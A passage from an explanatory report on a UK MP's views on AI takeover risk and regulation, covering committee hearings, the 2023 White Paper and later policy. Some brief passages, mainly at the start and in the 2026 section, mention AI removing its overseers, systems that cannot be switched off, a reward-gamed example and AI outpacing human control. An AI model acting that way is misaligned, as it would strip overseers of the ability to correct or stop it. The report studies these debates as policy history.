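The replies were mostly about process. Milward recommended broad principles like those Mary Warnock's inquiry drew up for human embryology. Gennai described consulting outside experts and testing Google's plans against imagined futures, while Joseph wanted more international collaboration and clear safeguards. None of them explained how to stop an AI from removing its overseers.

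Another Conservative MP, Katherine Fletcher, tried again, asking about the long-term planning systems that had worried Cohen and whether anyone could switch one off. Milward did not know what such a system was and said Microsoft wasn't developing one. Gennai did not share the fear of losing control, because people design AI and set its objectives. The dog in the Seine is a fair counterexample, since the people of Paris set its reward too. Joseph proposed keeping a human in the loop, which Metcalfe had asked about, along with continuing checks and other AI models to test the results.

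### Did he change his mind?

Metcalfe visited the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI with the committee that spring, probably in May. The report on his website mentions Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Hinton's resignation from Google to warn about AI that could surpass human intelligence. Metcalfe endorsed neither man's position. He said that AI could change society in ways ranging "from domination and replacement to enhancement and augmentation", and that people had to ensure it enhanced human life. He now listed domination as a possibility, but he did so in a statement thanking a university, which is weak evidence that he took the risk seriously.

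On 8 November 2023, a week after the government's AI Safety Summit, Metcalfe asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative at the summit, whether a model might learn from the government's own safety tests. Officials would be testing it with knowledge that the companies lacked, and he did not want to give "the bad actor" an advantage. His question was about criminals or terrorists misusing AI, not about AI escaping control. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ChatGPT did not carry over what it learned from one session to the next, and that the government had negotiated access on terms that kept its inputs out of future models.

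He also said people should remember that AI is a tool, "a means to an end". He wondered aloud whether telling the public when they are dealing with AI would be like telling them that someone had used a tool. He often wanted to guard against alarm as well as harm. In February he had asked Shadbolt whether the public needed to understand data better, so that they would not give too much credence to the risks of opening it up.

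In January, Metcalfe had stated as a fact that there was nothing artificial or intelligent about AI. In November, he described this as something people had said over the years, and finished by asking whether it was still true and whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought sentience was extremely unlikely and beside the point, since someone killed by a robot would not care whether it was conscious. But he thought AI was starting to have intelligence, if that means the ability to achieve goals in an uncertain environment, and he said some very intelligent people in the field thought that AI could match humans across all domains within a decade.

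Clifford's distinction supports Cohen's argument, which required AI to be capable but not conscious. Metcalfe did not dispute the distinction, though he had little chance to because the session was almost over.

Metcalfe doesn't seem to have moved from scoffing in January to concern in November, since he called for regulation to prevent a takeover on the same morning that he called the scenario unrealistic. His role also explains some of the difference, because he was questioning an academic with alarming views in January and three optimistic companies in February.

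His role doesn't explain everything, because he told the companies that the short horizon was "my concern", which sounds like his own view. Most likely, he always thought a takeover improbable but worth guarding against, and during 2023 he became less sure that AI was not intelligent. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn the word "unrealistic".

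## How did Metcalfe want AI to be regulated?

Metcalfe favoured light regulation that left companies free to innovate, but he wanted regulators and the public to understand AI better. He doesn't seem to have published a detailed plan or called for an AI law. In January 2023 he asked whether a single regulator should take charge of AI to prevent gaps. His co-chair, Lord Clement-Jones, was more concerned that regulators would have no power to enforce the rules.

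### "Not interfering too much"

In July 2022 the Conservative government published a policy paper on AI regulation, with "pro-innovation" in the title, and invited comments. Metcalfe (2022) welcomed it that September in *Parliamentary Tech Champion*. The paper aimed to make the UK the best place in the world to start an AI company, and he thought it promising that both this aim and the title stressed "not interfering too much with innovation". He didn't discuss what the rules should require, and he mentioned none of the six risks he had listed in 2019. His piece was short and promotional, so the omission may not mean much.

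He was more demanding on 1 November 2022, when he chaired a panel on transparency at the UK Internet Governance Forum, the national branch of a United Nations initiative. According to UK IGF's *UK Internet Governance Forum Report 2022* (2022), he had found that data underpinned everything the AI group studied. He asked whether enough people knew that organisations were collecting their data, and how and why. He warned that misuse of data could create bias, intended or not, and urged greater scrutiny. In a statement on his website, Metcalfe said "we have to take control of" AI to ensure transparency and accountability.

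Metcalfe did not say who should do the scrutinising. One panellist, Bridget Boakye of the Tony Blair Institute, argued that users should not have to work out alone what happens to their data. She wanted the organisations that collect it to deliver standards for its use. Evert Haasdijk of Deloitte, one of the AI group's sponsors, wanted organisations to be open about their decisions to automate, their reasons for collecting data and what people can do about errors. These aims are sensible, but a company that gains from secrecy has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. The AI group's 2017 proposal for audits had the same weakness because it included no penalties.

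### One regulator or many?

On 25 January 2023, Metcalfe told the Science Committee's witnesses that some regulation was obviously necessary and asked who would do it. He wanted to know whether the existing regulators had the expertise and capacity to intervene when they had to, without stifling research. Manish Patel of Jiva.ai said they had the expertise but not enough people or money. Metcalfe took this to mean that "we need to build expert capacity". Patel agreed, but he didn't think the medicines regulator should be made much bigger. He suggested that it draw on experts in universities.

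Metcalfe then asked whether a single department or regulator should be responsible for all AI governance, to prevent gaps, or whether the "mixed landscape" was useful. Katherine Holden of techUK had just told him that small companies struggled with overlapping guidance, and she wanted somebody to map the rules to find overlaps and gaps. But she preferred to keep the mixture, "as long as things do not fall through the cracks". She suggested that a body such as the government's Office for AI could bring the right regulators together, and that one of them could take the lead on each use of the technology. Patel had nothing to add. Metcalfe then said "Perfect", which may have been agreement or just politeness.

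Holden's condition is difficult to check, because people who fall into a gap between regulators may not know which regulator failed them, or that AI was involved. Her map would help, but a body that can only convene regulators depends on their goodwill to fill the gaps it finds. A single regulator would instead need to understand medicine, banking and policing, and would probably argue with the existing regulators over who was responsible for what.

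The last question was about live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces. Metcalfe thought people tended to discuss it negatively. He said it might quickly find an abducted child in a football crowd, but added, "I am not suggesting we roll it out." Holden agreed that regulators should not lose the technology's benefits in trying to prevent its harms. The Labour MP Dawn Butler disagreed. She said looking for a known person in a crowd was very different from picking out somebody the police had decided was a criminal, and cited Randall Reid, an American who spent almost a week in jail for a robbery he was nowhere near.

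Metcalfe's example is fair, but it doesn't settle how strict the law should be. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places but allows targeted searches for abducted and missing people. A country can therefore have the benefit he described under much tighter rules than Britain's.

### Five principles and no new law

The government published its White Paper two months later, in March 2023. It chose not to create an AI regulator or introduce an AI bill. Existing regulators would apply five principles:

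- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably, and people should keep checking them for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should know when an organisation is using AI and be able to find out enough about how it reaches decisions.
- **Fairness:** AI should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** somebody should be clearly responsible for the system.
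- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Each regulator would work out what the principles meant in its own field. For an AI tool that reads hospital scans, the medicines regulator would check whether it was safe, and the Information Commissioner would check how it used patients' data. The principles had no legal force, though the government said it might later require regulators to take them into account. A central team would watch for risks that crossed sectors and try to keep the regulators consistent.

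Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Science Committee, defended this starting point in a Commons debate on 29 June 2023. According to the transcript in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that if companies use AI to discover drugs or diagnose disease, it makes sense to draw on the medicines regulator's long experience of clinical trials. Matt Warman, a former technology minister, thought existing law covered most of the problems, since employers may not discriminate whether or not they use AI. He wanted Parliament to look for the loopholes, as it had when it made "upskirting" an offence. Holden had told Metcalfe's committee that the regulators could "start tomorrow", whereas a bill would have to go through Parliament, and that the EU would have to keep updating its list of high-risk uses.

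One of Warman's own examples shows the weakness of this approach. Warehouse companies collect data on their workers' temperature and movements, and could probably infer that a worker is pregnant. Treating her worse for being pregnant is already illegal, but she can't complain about an inference she doesn't know about. It also isn't obvious whose job it is to find out, because the Information Commissioner deals with the data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission with the discrimination.

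The White Paper plan also suited products better than the models they are built on. The same language model may be used in a bank's chatbot, a school's marking software and a doctor's note-taker. Three regulators could each examine one product, and none of them would be responsible for the company that built the model. Using existing regulators is a good plan in medicine, where the regulator has experience and real powers, but a much worse one where responsibility is already divided.

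### The Science Committee asks for a bill

The Science Committee soon wanted more than the White Paper offered. In an interim report in August 2023, it set out twelve challenges for AI governance and urged the government to include a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws. The committee feared that other countries' rules would otherwise become the standard. The twelfth challenge was existential risk. The committee noted that some people considered AI a major threat to human life, and said that if this was possible, governance had to protect national security. This cautious wording fits what Clark had told the Commons in June, when he called much of the talk of catastrophe speculative and asked for "cool, analytical heads".

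The King's Speech did not include an AI bill. In its final report in May 2024, the committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach fell short. It also thought the £10 million ministers had promised regulators was too little. It wanted more emphasis on testing the outputs of "black box" systems, since their inner workings might stay unexplained. Metcalfe had suggested something similar to Michael Cohen in January 2023.

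A select committee agrees its reports collectively, so Metcalfe's membership alone does not show that he wanted a bill. His own remarks around that time were about something else.

### Telling the public

In 2020, Metcalfe called "a sound education of AI that reaches all citizens" indispensable if everyone was to benefit. He raised the subject in the Commons on 15 November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023). He asked Saqib Bhatti, the new technology minister, what the government had discussed about raising public awareness of AI's effects on society and that content might not be what it seems. Bhatti replied that the recent AI Safety Summit had received "immense coverage" and that the government's approach was pragmatic and proportionate, but he did not mention any plan to inform the public.

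Metcalfe had another chance on 26 February 2024, when he chaired an AI group forum with Bhatti as its guest. The published record, APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), is a "creative transcript", so its wording may not be exactly what the speakers said.

Bhatti explained the government's latest plans. Regulators had until the end of April to say how they would approach AI, and would share the £10 million. A new central function with a steering committee would keep their approaches consistent. The companies building the most powerful systems were voluntarily letting the government's AI Safety Institute test those systems. Bhatti accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary. He also had a "personal mission" to talk as much about the opportunities as the risks, and complained that he had once spent 90% of an interview on opportunities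 but the headlines were only about risks.

Zoe Webster, who ran AI at BT and was the first outside speaker, wanted more compulsion than the minister did, and supported compulsory reporting by developers. She was shocked at how badly suppliers answered basic questions about the AI they were trying to sell BT, and thought smaller customers would find it even harder to get answers. Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep up with companies that could outspend them, although he mainly wanted the government to help people adopt AI faster. Neither BT nor Cognizant was listed as a sponsor of the AI group then, but both were by that October.

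Clement-Jones asked how the government could build testing, risk management and audit into its standards without making them compulsory "in some shape or form". He compared the plan to expecting companies to follow guidelines while giving regulators no tools to hold them to account. He later turned part of this argument into a bill, introduced in the Lords in September 2024, that would require public authorities to assess the impact of algorithms before using them in decisions about people.

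Bhatti answered that binding measures would come "when the time is right", and that rushing them would derail innovation. He added that one of the European politicians behind the EU's AI Act had told him the UK had got it right. One politician's compliment is weak evidence. A better argument for waiting is that early rules can go out of date quickly. The EU had to rework its draft act after ChatGPT appeared.

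Even so, Clement-Jones had the stronger argument, because Bhatti had accepted that binding rules were needed without giving any test for when to introduce them. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI then asked what such rules might look like. Bhatti referred him to the government's published response and warned that ministers would not "stand idly by" if developers pulled out of the voluntary process. Companies could not tell from this threat what they would have to do.

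Metcalfe reminded Bhatti of his earlier question in the Commons and asked whether his view had changed. He said the government had put a lot of effort into teaching people about banking fraud, and that people with bad intentions might ignore any rules on AI. He asked whether there was a need for "some kind of body to act as a buffer and filter", which would check that information was what it appeared to be.

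This was probably the most interventionist idea Metcalfe raised, though he put it as a question and gave no details. He was right that a law against deceptive content does little to stop someone abroad who is willing to break it. But a body that filters information during an election would have enormous power, and a government would be tempted to use it against its critics. A narrower version might check only where a video came from and leave voters to judge its content. Warman had suggested compulsory watermarks for AI-generated videos, which would help with honest users but not with the people Metcalfe was worried about.

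Bhatti said he had to be careful because of sensitive conversations with the social media companies, but that those companies should act without waiting for a law. He agreed about public education, and admitted that he had given his personal details that morning to a caller about car insurance without checking who it was. In the published reply, he did not say whether he wanted the new body.

### The law in 2026

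Two years after Metcalfe left Parliament, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gave a clear answer to his question about gaps. The UK has many laws and regulators that may apply to AI, it said, but "no single body co-ordinates" them. The committee, which has members from both Houses, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and said that the gaps would leave some people with no redress when AI harmed them. Its examples included systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. It also objected that powerful developers could pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent the harm.

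The mixed landscape was therefore not working by Holden's own condition. It was also not what Bhatti had promised, since his central function was meant to make the regulators coherent. The committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Its evidence of gaps supports the case for a co-ordinator with legal powers. The need for a new regulator is less certain, because an existing one could perhaps do the job if Parliament gave it the authority and staff.

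The Labour government had not committed to any of this. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote that September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Narayan (2026) said ministers were examining how the existing framework needed to respond and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government had two months to answer the human rights report, and had not done so by 17 November.

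On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under these, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, but did not announce an AI bill or regulator.

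His immediate reason was a letter from the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) published a transcript in which the prime minister quotes the institute's warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the four principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried and thought governments needed to intervene.

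The guardrails could deal with part of the White Paper's weakness if other countries agree to them, because they apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. They would do less for a prisoner whom software has profiled unfairly or a worker it has wrongly flagged. The Cabinet committee might eventually decide to close the gaps between regulators that Metcalfe asked about, although its job is to bring ministers together.
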